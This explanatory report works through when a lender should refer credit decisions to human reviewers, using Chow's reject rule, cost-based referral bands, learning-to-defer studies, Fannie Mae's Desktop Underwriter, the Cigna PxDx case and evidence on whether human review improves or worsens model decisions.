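The online lender should send an application to an underwriter when a review is worth more than either approving or refusing it automatically. That depends on what a review costs, how well underwriters tell good borrowers from bad ones, and what each kind of mistake costs, so no single confidence level suits every product. With the figures used below, the lender would review applicants whose estimated probability of default is between 3.3% and 15.7%.

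### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify a difficult case. Researchers call this the reject option, but in lending it means referring the application to a person, not refusing it. Under the rule as stated in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), a system should decline to decide when the expected loss from its prediction is at least as large as the loss assigned to not deciding.

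With two possible outcomes, the rule produces a band, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. If c is the cost of a referral as a fraction of the cost of a mistake, and p is the probability of default, the system should refer the case when

c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c

If every mistake costs $300 and a referral costs $30, then c is 0.1, and the system refers every case with a probability between 10% and 90%. It acts alone only when it is more than 90% confident of the outcome, which is the flat "90% confidence" rule a vendor might suggest.

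That rule is right only if approving a bad borrower costs the same as refusing a good one, and if the $30 includes the cost of any mistakes the reviewer makes. But the online lender loses $5,400 on a default and only $600 when it refuses someone who would have repaid, and its underwriters make mistakes that the $30 doesn't cover.

### Working out the lender's referral band

Suppose a full review takes an underwriter 45 minutes and costs the lender $30. The underwriter approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and stops 50% of those who would default, and she does equally well at every score. These rates are assumptions, and a real lender would have to measure its own. The three possible actions are worth:

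- approval: $600 − $6,000p
- refusal: $0
- review: 0.9 × (1 − p) × $600 − 0.5 × p × $5,400 − $30 = $510 − $3,240p

Review beats approval when p is above 90 / 2,760, or 3.3%. It beats refusal when p is below 510 / 3,240, or 15.7%.

| Probability of default | Approval | Refusal | Review | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $480 | $0 | $445 | Approve |
| 5% | $300 | $0 | $348 | Review |
| 8% | $120 | $0 | $251 | Review |
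| 10% | $0 | $0 | $186 | Review |
| 12% | −$120 | $0 | $121 | Review |
| 15% | −$300 | $0 | $24 | Review |
| 20% | −$600 | $0 | −$138 | Refuse |

The lender gains the most from a review at 10%, where it would otherwise have no reason to prefer approval or refusal. The gain shrinks by about $28 for each percentage point below 10% and $32 for each point above it. The old 10% cut-off now matters only when no underwriter is available.

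At the lower end of the band, 5%, the lender can be 95% sure that the applicant will repay. A review is still worth its cost because one default costs as much as nine repaid loans earn.

### How the band moves

The same calculation gives quite different bands when one of the assumptions changes.

| Change to the example | Value of a review | Referral band |
|---|---|---|
| None | $510 − $3,240p | 3.3% to 15.7% |
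| Underwriter stops only 30% of defaulters | $510 − $4,320p | 5.4% to 11.8% |
| Underwriter approves 90% of everyone | $510 − $5,400p | None |
| A review costs $100 | $440 − $3,240p | 5.8% to 13.6% |
| A wrongful refusal also costs the customer $400 | $470 − $3,200p | 4.6% to 24.2% |

The underwriters' accuracy matters most. If an underwriter approves 90% of applicants regardless of whether they would repay, the lender should not refer anyone to her, because each review costs $30 and gives no information about who would repay. An underwriter who never made a mistake would be worth using for almost all applicants, those with an estimated default risk between 0.6% and 95%.

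The assumption that the underwriter does equally well at every score is probably wrong. Underwriters who see the score are likely to approve fewer people at 20% than at 5%. If they adjusted sensibly, reviews would be worth more at both ends and the band would be wider.

When the underwriting team is fully booked, each new review displaces another, so its cost includes what the lender would have gained from the displaced review. If a review takes $30 in wages and the displaced one would have gained the lender $70, the new review costs $100.

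In the last row, refusing someone who would have repaid costs $400 more than before because the lender counts the harm to her, such as the higher interest she pays elsewhere. This also raises the break-even point for automatic decisions from 10% to 15.6%. But the lender should then count the harm to borrowers who default as well. If a default costs the borrower $2,000 and the lender counts only that harm, the band is 2.4% to 12.0%. Counting both harms gives 3.4% to 18.9%. Counting only one would shift the band towards more lending or less, and the lender should make that choice openly.

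### What is wrong with a flat "90% confidence" rule

A lender that followed the flat rule would make mistakes on both sides of its 10% cut-off. It would automatically approve everyone below 10%, even though reviewing applicants at 8% would gain it $131 each. It would also send everyone between 10% and 90% to an underwriter. At 25%, a review loses $300 on average, because the underwriter approves half of the people who will default. If 2,000 applicants a month averaged 25%, the reviews would take 1,500 hours and lose $600,000. If underwriters became stricter at high scores, the loss would be smaller, but the reviews would take just as many hours.

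The rule has the same fault in other products. A bank with a 90% threshold applies it equally to blocking a $40 card payment and releasing a $20,000 transfer. Blocking the payment mostly inconveniences the customer, but if the transfer is fraudulent, the bank may never get the money back.

Any threshold also depends on accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) adds that the rule does not perform well when the estimates have significant errors, and reports a proposal by Fumera and colleagues to use separate thresholds for each class. In the lender's reliability table, 1,500 borrowers with an average estimate of 3% defaulted at a rate of 6%. The 3%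 estimate puts them just outside the band, so the lender would approve most of them automatically. At the true rate, a review would have gained $76 on each, or about $113,000 in total. The lender should therefore correct its estimates before it sets a band.

Even an accurate probability doesn't show whether a review will help. Of the two applicants at 8%, one has a long credit file and a plausible range of 7% to 9%, and the other has a thin file and a range of 2% to 20%. Under the assumed rates, an underwriter who reviews people at 8% refuses about 13% of them, and 30% of those she refuses would have defaulted, compared with 4.6% of those she approves. She could plausibly separate thin-file applicants this well by asking for bank statements, but it is hard to see how she could do so for applicants whose risk stays between 7% and 9% whatever she finds. The lender should give priority to the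 thin file, although both applicants fall in the same band.

### When there are more referrals than reviewers

Suppose 4,500 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applicants fall between 3.3% and 15.7%. Reviewing them all would take 3,375 hours, or about 22 underwriters working 150 hours a month. If the lender employs ten, they can complete 2,000 reviews a month. The lender should start with the applicants closest to 10% and work outwards until the team reaches that limit.

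The lender would probably lose less than the missing 2,500 reviews suggest. Chow showed that referring more cases reduces errors at a diminishing rate, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes referral as most effective at first and less so as the desired error rate falls. Hiring a twenty-second underwriter would therefore help the lender much less than hiring an eleventh.

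Firms can measure this trade-off directly in fraud work. *DKFraudNet* ranks users by their fraud score and calculates the smallest share that reviewers must check to find a given share of the fraud. If a bank can find 80% of fraud by reviewing 3% of its accounts with one model and 6% with another, its reviewers check half as many accounts with the first. The measure doesn't show whether reviewers recognize the fraud when they see it.

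Capacity also varies from day to day. A team that can handle 2,000 reviews a month may have 200 applications waiting on a Monday and four people off sick. The lender needs to decide in advance whether those applicants wait or get an automatic decision at the 10% cut-off. Applicants near the cut-off should usually wait, because review is most useful for them, unless delays drive many of them to other lenders.

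### Learning to defer

Chow's rule depends on the model's uncertainty but not on who will review the case. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed *learning to defer*, which trains a system to predict when a person is more likely than the model to be right. Later researchers extended the method to teams, so that the system can assign a case to the model or to one of several reviewers.

Suppose a freelancer with an 8% probability of default applies to the online lender. Underwriter A rejects 60% of freelancers who would default, while underwriter B rejects only 30%, and both approve 90% of those who would repay. A review by A is worth $294 and a review by B is worth $164, compared with $120 for automatic approval. Sending the case to A instead of B is therefore worth another $130, even though the confidence score is the same.

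When reviewers have limited capacity, the system has to plan their assignments together. Suppose A has time for one more case, and the queue holds the freelancer's application and a thin file, which is worth $300 if A takes it and $280 if B does. If the thin file comes first and the system gives each case to the best available person, A takes the thin file and B takes the freelancer, for a total of $464. Giving the freelancer to A and the thin file to B is worth $574.

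*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called DeCCaF that does this in three parts. One model estimates the outcome, and another uses past decisions to estimate how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case. An optimizer then finds the best set of assignments without exceeding anyone's workload limit. DeCCaF needs only one reviewer's decision on each past case, while many earlier methods needed every reviewer's decision on every case, which few firms could afford.

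The researchers train the model and the routing separately. Some methods train them together, which lets the model become more accurate on the cases it will decide at the expense of those it will pass to people. The researchers argue that joint training makes the system fragile when staffing changes. If half the lender's underwriters were ill, the model would have to decide cases it hadn't been trained to handle well.

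A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An underwriter's records can show how many of the people she approved defaulted, but not how many would-be defaulters she refused. The lender would therefore find it hard to measure the 50% in the example without approving a random sample of the people she would refuse.

### What the fraud-review experiments found

Much of the published evidence on learning to defer in finance comes from simulations. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) used one million artificial bank account applications, generated from anonymized real ones, and 50 simulated fraud analysts. The analysts' errors depend on the details of the application and, for most of them, on the model's score. The study tested several ways of dividing the work in 300 scenarios with different daily capacities and absences.

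The simplest method automatically declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sent the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until the team reached capacity, and accepted the rest. Two more elaborate methods tried to predict which analyst would do best on each case. The cost measure counted a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly declined honest applicant as about 0.05. The model alone had a cost of 918. With a mixed team, the simplest method reduced this to between 746 and 768 and beat both of the others in every setting.

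The researchers suggest that there was too little data on actual frauds to predict each analyst's mistakes well. The method that planned a batch of assignments together did better than the simple one when every analyst on the team was easier to predict, for example because they relied heavily on the model's score. A firm with a few thousand past reviews and a varied team may therefore gain little from modelling each reviewer.

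The same experiment illustrates Chow's diminishing returns. With the mixed team, letting analysts review up to 50% of cases instead of 20% changed the cost of the simple method by less than 2%, so a bank would have paid for more than twice as many reviews with almost no benefit.

Learning to defer performed better in the later DeCCaF experiments. The researchers used the same kind of data, teams of nine simulated analysts, individual workload limits and three ratios between the costs of the two errors. DeCCaF matched or outperformed the alternatives, and reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

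These simulations test the method of routing cases more than the analysts who review them. In the DeCCaF tests, the researchers simulated analysts whose decisions would, on average, cost less than automatically rejecting every flagged application. A real firm has to check whether its analysts meet that standard. Simulated analysts also don't get tired, hurry or learn from each other. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, though they published their data and code for others to check. The FiFAR team says a firm would need data on real experts before using such a system.

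More recent work has the same limitation. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) introduced a benchmark that records when users accept or override a model's advice, but these users are also simulated, and the scenarios come from healthcare, cybersecurity and connected devices.

### Desktop Underwriter: a referral system in use

American mortgage lenders have used a referral system for decades. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, runs Desktop Underwriter, software that assesses whether a loan is acceptable for Fannie Mae to buy. One possible result is "Refer with Caution". According to the guideline text reproduced in Homebuyer.com's *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, last amended in February 2023, this means that the loan's combination of risk factors makes serious delinquency more likely than in approved cases, and that the risk exceeds what Fannie Mae accepts for loans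 assessed by the software.

The lender should then check that the borrower's income, assets and debts are correct, look for errors in the credit report, and consider whether extenuating circumstances explain serious credit problems. It can correct any errors and resubmit the application. If the result does not change, the lender may underwrite the loan manually, provided Fannie Mae buys manually underwritten loans of that type. Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) makes the lender fully responsible for evaluating the risk of such a loan and documenting how it did so.

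"Refer with Caution" means that the risk is too high, not that the software is unsure. It covers loans far above the limit as well as those just above it, whereas the referral band stops where a review is no longer worth its cost. Fannie Mae lets each lender decide whether to spend time on a review.

Some lenders do not manually underwrite referred cases. The mortgage lender eLEND (2025) permits neither manual underwriting nor "Refer with Caution" recommendations in its guidelines for these loans, so it effectively refuses applicants whose cases are still referred after any corrections. Part of the reason may be that Fannie Mae's limited waiver of some of the promises lenders make about the loans they sell does not cover manually underwritten loans, so the lender carries more of the risk if its underwriter is wrong. Referral would also amount to refusal at the online lender if its underwriters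 had no time to review cases, or if their managers blamed them for every default.

Desktop Underwriter also distinguishes risk from eligibility. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-06, Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023) covers loans that have acceptable credit risk but break another rule, a problem that a larger down payment might fix. The online lender could likewise tell its underwriters whether the model or a policy rule triggered a referral, because each calls for a different investigation.

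An approval does not end the lender's duties either. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) requires lenders to check the data they submitted and to act if the file contains grounds for a different decision. Its example is a foreclosure that appears on the credit report but that the software failed to detect, so the software's confidence in its decision would not account for it.

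### Cases to review whatever the score

A confidence score can't measure how much harm a decision would do or reveal facts that the model never received, so the lender needs triggers that send a case to a person regardless of the score.

One is loan size. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of referral can vary by case, and the same idea applies when every review costs $30 but the loans differ in size. Suppose profits and losses are proportional to the loan. For a $1,000 loan, a tenth of the usual size, the review band is empty because $30 is half the profit on a repaid loan. For a $40,000 loan, the band is 2.4% to 16.4%, only slightly wider than for a loan of the usual size. This is a good reason to exempt tiny loans from review, but not to review every large one. The reason to review all loans above a certain size is that the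 model may have seen few loans of $40,000, and a single wrong estimate can cost $21,600.

To judge whether an action is irreversible, the lender should consider whether it could still undo it the next day. It can reverse a mistaken refusal by making an offer, though the applicant may have gone elsewhere. A bank usually can't recover money that a fraudster has already moved abroad. It is often better to take a temporary step while a person reviews the case, such as holding a transfer for two hours instead of releasing it or closing the account. The delay can also harm the customer, for example if a deposit on a flat is due that afternoon, so someone has to be available to review the case quickly.

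Vulnerable customers may need a person to handle their case even when the model is confident and correct. Suppose an applicant writes that her husband died last month and that she needs $10,000 for household bills. Her credit history could be excellent, and the model could estimate her risk at 2% because it has no information about his lost income. A disclosure like hers can trigger a referral whether it appears in the application form, call-centre notes or a complaint. The lender should refer such cases to someone trained to discuss them, and should not treat the disclosure as a reason to refuse.

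Finally, the lender should send a random sample of automatic decisions to its underwriters. If it makes 5,500 automatic decisions a month, a 1% sample would be 55 reviews and cost $1,650. Without the sample, underwriters see only applications inside the band, so the lender cannot find out how well they would judge applications outside it or notice that the band is in the wrong place. An underwriter's review can't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the lender also needs the small random sample of approvals described earlier.

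Firms may add a trigger after every incident and never remove any. If the lender's triggers sent 1,500 cases a month to underwriters who can review only 2,000, that would leave only 500 reviews for the applicants near 10%.

### When referral widens the gap between groups

Referring uncertain cases to a person normally makes the remaining automatic decisions more accurate on average, but it can make them less accurate for some groups. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, call this an insidious failure because the system can appear to work well if nobody checks each group separately.

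For example, suppose the lender's model makes 1,000 decisions about employees, of which 900 are right, and 1,000 about freelancers, of which 800 are right. Most of its mistakes about employees are close calls, but it makes its mistakes about freelancers with high confidence because it has learned to treat uneven monthly income as a sign of financial trouble. The lender sends the 200 least certain cases in each group to a reviewer. These include 80 of the 100 mistakes about employees but only 30 of the 200 about freelancers.

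| Group | Accuracy before referral | Accuracy of the remaining 800 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 90% | 97.5% |
| Freelancers | 80% | 78.8% |
| Average | 85% | 88.1% |

The average improves by about three points, while the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to nearly 19. The lender has sent underwriters 170 freelancers whom the model had judged correctly, and left 170 mistaken decisions in place. According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), the effect appears when a model relies on spurious correlations, such as the one here between uneven income and default. A group's accuracy before any referral is a strong indicator of how large the disparity will be.

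Jones and colleagues propose fixing the model first. They found that referral can still work well when the model starts out equally accurate for every group. To equalize accuracy, they trained the model with group distributionally robust optimization, which focuses on the group with the worst results instead of the average. The method requires data on which group each person belongs to, and US lenders generally may not ask personal-loan applicants about their race. A lender can still apply it to groups it does record, such as freelancers or people with thin credit files.

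Another response is that accuracy on the automatic decisions is only part of the result. If underwriters correct most of the mistakes they receive, a group with more referrals could end up better off overall. A referral can give an applicant a fair review, but it can also just add a three-day wait for the same answer. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only accuracy and left the cost of referral, and the fairness of referring one group more often, for later work.

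The FiFAR simulation measured final decisions, including those the analysts made. With the model alone, honest younger applicants were declined at 33% of the rate for honest applicants aged 50 or over. The simple referral method with the mixed team lowered this ratio to 29% or 30%, slightly widening the age gap even as it reduced total costs. Planning the assignments together raised the ratio to about 36% when analysts could review half the cases. When every analyst was biased against older applicants, the simple method's ratio was as low as 19%. Human review can therefore widen or reduce a disparity, so a lender should compare final decisions by group, not just the model's.

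### Who should approve a change to the thresholds?

Small movements in either of the lender's two thresholds cost little. At 4%, for example, a review gains only $20 over automatic approval. The chief risk officer can therefore let the head of lending move the lower threshold between 3% and 4% and the upper one between 14% and 17%. Larger changes should need the chief risk officer's approval and a check by a validator. The same rule should apply to changes in the assumptions behind the band, such as the share of defaulters that underwriters stop, because someone could justify almost any threshold by changing them. The head of lending should not be able to approve her own estimate of that share, because she earns a bonus on each loan.

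Two recent changes at Fannie Mae show what a useful notice contains. In November 2025 it removed Desktop Underwriter's minimum credit score, which was 620 according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*, and relied instead on the software's own minimum risk standard. Fannie Mae explained the reason in *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* and predicted a negligible effect on approvals. It then changed the risk standard itself for new applications from 27 June 2026. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1 June Update* (2026) attributed this change to a regular review of market conditions and loan performance, and predicted a moderate reduction in approvals. Fannie Mae added this item to the notes on 17 June, ten days before the change.

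These notices give the date, the reason, the applications affected and the expected result, but not the size of the June change or the name of the person who approved it. Fannie Mae has good reasons not to publish everything, since people could exploit an exact threshold. The online lender's internal record should be more complete and include:

- the old and new thresholds, and the exact time the change takes effect;
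- the reason, with the costs, default rates and reviewer performance used in the calculation;
- the expected effect on approvals, defaults, underwriters' hours and different groups of applicants;
- the people who proposed, checked and approved the change;
- the date when someone will compare the forecast with the results, and the result that would reverse the change.

Each application also needs a record of the thresholds that applied to it. Without that record, the head of customer outcomes cannot tell a complainant why she was refused on Tuesday when an applicant with the same score got a review on Monday.

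The same controls should cover temporary changes, which are easy to overlook. Suppose the queue is full on a Friday and an operations manager narrows the band to 9% to 11%. If 300 applicants at 8% then get automatic approval, the lender gives up about $39,000. This could be sensible for one afternoon, but the software should restore the approved band on Monday unless the chief risk officer agrees to extend the change.

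## Does human review make the decisions better?

The lender's referral band is based on the assumption that an underwriter approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and stops 50% of those who would default. Field studies suggest that some reviewers improve on a model's decisions and others make them worse. Reviewers seem to help most when they have information about the applicant that the model lacks, along with the time and a good reason to use it.

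Some studies compare people with a machine that does the whole job. Others test whether people improve a machine's recommendations by changing them, which is closer to what the online lender's underwriters do.

### Car loans: people against a machine

In 2013 one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States launched an automated underwriting system alongside its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application to one or the other. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the human underwriters' loans.

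Both figures are relative. In a 2021 presentation of the study, Jansen and colleagues reported a profit rate of 26.4% on the underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points more on the machine's. The machine's loans had a default rate 1.6 points lower and an interest rate 0.44 points higher, so part of the extra profit probably came from charging more rather than from better predictions of who would repay.

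The underwriters had a reason to be generous because they were bidding against other lenders for each loan. Their employer required an exception and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value. The underwriters favoured loans just below that limit, such as $12,400 on a $10,000 car, and made them to riskier borrowers at lower rates. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

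The underwriters and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on risky and complex ones. This weakens the case for the online lender's referral band, which sends doubtful cases to a person. However, the car lender's underwriters made their own decisions instead of reviewing the machine's, so the experiment cannot show whether their review would have improved the machine's decisions.

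### Letting lenders adjust the model's recommendation

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) got better results when they gave people more freedom to change a model's recommendation. They worked with Credit2B, a company that gives suppliers a credit score and a recommended credit line for each business customer. A supplier that delivers $50,000 of goods and gives the buyer 45 days to pay is making a short loan, normally without interest.

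The experiment covered 428 of these lenders and almost 500,000 borrowers. Half the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider that let them move the recommended credit line up or down. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more for lenders with the slider than for those without it. A default here meant that money due in one month was overdue by the next, which is an early sign of trouble rather than a final loss.

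The benefit came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media. The lenders seem to have had information about the more obscure companies that the model lacked. For example, one buyer had assured its supplier of payment because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms", which is weak evidence of creditworthiness but would not appear in a payment record.

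When many lenders competed for a borrower, those with the slider had worse payment results than those without it. Their sales orders also rose by 68% more, so they may have knowingly accepted slower payers to win business. A model trained only to predict late payment cannot account for the value of those extra sales.

The findings warrant caution. Lenders without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than review with no review. Two months is a short time to judge a loan portfolio. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, which makes the differences between groups of borrowers less certain. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

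### When officers overrule the model on most loans

A Chinese company that lends to small businesses used only a model to approve or reject loan applications from 2021 to mid-2023. A cap on interest rates then made it harder to charge enough for risky loans, and the model rejected so many applicants that the company struggled to grow. It hired loan officers to make the final decisions, usually after a 30-minute online meeting with the applicant.

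*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied the loans that these officers approved in 2024, 61% of which the model had recommended refusing. It compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of the profit under the model's recommendation. On average, the officers' decisions earned less than this estimate, by about 0.5% of the loan amount, or $50 on a $10,000 loan. The officers did better than the model in 52% of cases, and the median difference was close to zero.

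The officers overruled the model very often, with little effect on average profit. Results varied widely, though, and the middle half covered a range of more than 6% of the loan amount, or $600 on a $10,000 loan. The study also leaves out everyone the officers refused, so it cannot show how often they wrongly turned away someone the model would have approved.

Overriding a model less often can lead to better decisions. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Tian Lu and his colleagues varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind a model's recommendation. Evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree with the model much more often, but they were right more often when they did. They did best when they overrode the model because its reasons seemed to contradict each other. These corrections mostly prevented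 good applicants from being refused, without significantly increasing risky approvals, but excessive disagreement made decisions worse.

Lu's model was already highly accurate, so a reviewer has few mistakes to correct and many opportunities to reverse a correct decision. Suppose the online lender's model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 applicants, and an underwriter reverses 60% of its wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones. She corrects 30 mistakes but makes about 48 new ones. If the model were wrong about 150 applicants, the same underwriter would correct 90 mistakes and make about 43. If all mistakes are equally serious, the lender should have her review the less accurate model's outputs but not the more accurate model's.

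### Do reviewers correct a discriminatory model?

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. The 1,411 participants worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany, and each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither.

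The applicants were real people who had earlier played a trust game. Each received a loan that tripled, then decided how much to return. The bankers earned what their chosen applicant had paid back. In the hiring version, applicants added up numbers for five minutes, and recruiters earned more if they chose someone who did this well.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, while those with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants followed the generic AI's advice as readily as the fair AI's, even though the researchers had told them which AI they were using and what relying on it could lead to.

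Participants did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Its advantage may be smaller with new applicants, though, because the researchers had no separate data to test their models on.

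Reviewers can reject much of a model's advice and still absorb its bias, which is a concern for the online lender. The experiment was an online game with small payments, so the size of the effect may be different at a bank. But it is good evidence against assuming that a reviewer will remove discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Research Centre that ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

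### Why the results differ

Whether human review improves a decision depends largely on what the reviewer knows. In the European experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the AI only information that participants could also see, so a participant who overrode it could apply a different opinion but had no new facts about the applicant. By contrast, Costello's suppliers dealt directly with their customers, and Chen's loan officers could ask an applicant about a lawsuit or whether relatives would help with repayment. Officers who recorded more of this kind of information added more profit.

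A reviewer's knowledge is of limited use if the reviewer is rewarded for something other than good decisions. Chen's officers did worse when they had personal connections to a borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when they might have been trying to meet a weekly target. The car underwriters' generosity just below the 125% limit fits this pattern. These findings support the online lender's rule that the underwriter who signs an override must not have a sales target.

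Workload may matter more than conflicts of interest or information from meetings. Measures of complexity and fatigue accounted for 38% of the explanatory power of Chen's statistical model, compared with 14% for conflicts of interest and 10% for meetings. Officers added less profit at busy times and in the half-hour before dinner. These are correlations, and harder applications might turn out worse whoever handles them. Chen and colleagues also cite Miao Liu, who studied more than 30,000 loans from another Chinese lender. He found that a machine-learning model beat loan officers partly because the officers used fewer of the available figures and relied too much on the most noticeable ones.

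Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right. Participants in the European study complained that they had no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. Feedback is difficult to give in lending because a borrower may take a year to default. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began explicitly judging its officers on defaults among the loans they had approved over the previous 12 months. Afterwards, the officers made better use of what they learned in meetings, and most conflicts of interest harmed their decisions less. But complexity and fatigue harmed their decisions more, perhaps because the officers had more to think about. A lender that judges its underwriters on defaults should probably also give them fewer cases.

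### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A reviewer with no time cannot use any of these advantages. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a computer system called PxDx to flag claims for tests and procedures that the insurer did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and had doctors sign off the refusals. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023) that the doctors approved these refusals in batches without looking at patient records.

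Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica obtained. That is about 100 hours of work in total. At 15 minutes per claim, the doctors would have needed 75,000 hours.

The 1.2-second average could hide a few careful reviews, since spending a minute on one claim in 50 and no time on the rest would produce the same average. But a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", and records ProPublica reviewed show that one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. Even if the director had spent 150 hours that month only on those claims, each would have received about nine seconds on average.

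In principle, this was a strong form of review, because Cigna's reviewers had medical training and the power to decide, and insurance laws in many states required them to review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. Former employees said the company knew that many patients would pay the bill to avoid the trouble of appealing, so appeals were unlikely to reveal mistakes.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that the company called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services went through PxDx. Cigna later argued that the plaintiffs had assumed an illegal scheme without alleging facts to support it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. Neither argument is about how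 long the doctors spent on the claims that did go through PxDx.

On 30 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. He dismissed the claims for denial of benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also found that three plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, could not sue over PxDx, because he accepted Cigna's evidence that it had not been used to refuse their treatment. Patients evidently find it hard to know whether a doctor, a computer or both turned them down.

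Another plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August 2026, so two named plaintiffs and a proposed class of other customers remained. The case was still open on 24 August, when the two sides jointly asked to extend the deadlines. The reported times are therefore still evidence from journalists, not findings of a court.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, raises problems with human oversight that go beyond the quality of Cigna's reviewers. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 40 policies and found two problems. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Second, requiring it anyway makes flawed algorithms look acceptable without correcting them, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility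 for the harm.

The same thing could happen at the online lender. Suppose a validator finds that the model wrongly flags 100 freelancers a month for refusal, and the head of lending launches it anyway because underwriters will check those cases. If the underwriters reverse 20% of the wrong refusals, 80 freelancers a month are still wrongly refused. The lender's records show that a person reviewed each case, which makes the known fault look as if it is under control.

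Human review can serve purposes besides accuracy. A refused applicant can point out an error to a person, who can explain the decision and change it. This is a good argument for appeals, but a weaker one for routine sign-off before the decision, when the applicant doesn't know about the review and the reviewer sees only what the model saw.

They can also point to rare cases. HIIG, a German research institute, calls human judgement "indispensable" in credit lending, particularly when a case is ambiguous. One example is the widow who mentions her husband's death in her application. If five of the lender's 10,000 applications are like this, handling them well would barely change the averages in an experiment. But an underwriter can help only if the lender's triggers send her those five cases. The car-loan results also give us reason not to assume that people do better on every difficult case.

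Applicants in the EU and the UK can usually demand a human review, so the law may settle whether a lender needs a reviewer. Green's objection still applies to what the lender claims the review achieves, because a lender may have to give an applicant a review without having any evidence that its reviews make the model safe.

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight". A government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification through a democratic process. A private lender has no electorate, but it can require the same kind of evidence. The chief risk officer could refuse to count underwriters as a safeguard for freelancers until tests show that the underwriters reverse most of the wrong rejections.

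### Why neither a 1% nor a 30% override rate proves anything

Many firms would start with the override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the action the model indicated. It is easy to calculate, but an excellent reviewer and a useless one can have the same rate. Each of these four underwriters reviews 1,000 cases.

| Underwriter | Override rate | Model's mistakes | Mistakes she reverses | Right outputs she reverses | Mistakes after review |
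|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1% | 100 | 1 | 9 | 108 |
| C | 30% | 300 | 280 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 30% | 50 | 15 | 285 | 320 |

Underwriter A has a good model and catches every mistake it makes. Underwriter B reverses cases at random, but a report would show the same rate of agreement with the model. Underwriter C's results could come from a fault in the bureau data. If so, a lender that told her to override less would stop her from correcting the errors it causes. Underwriter D also reverses cases at random, but more often than B.

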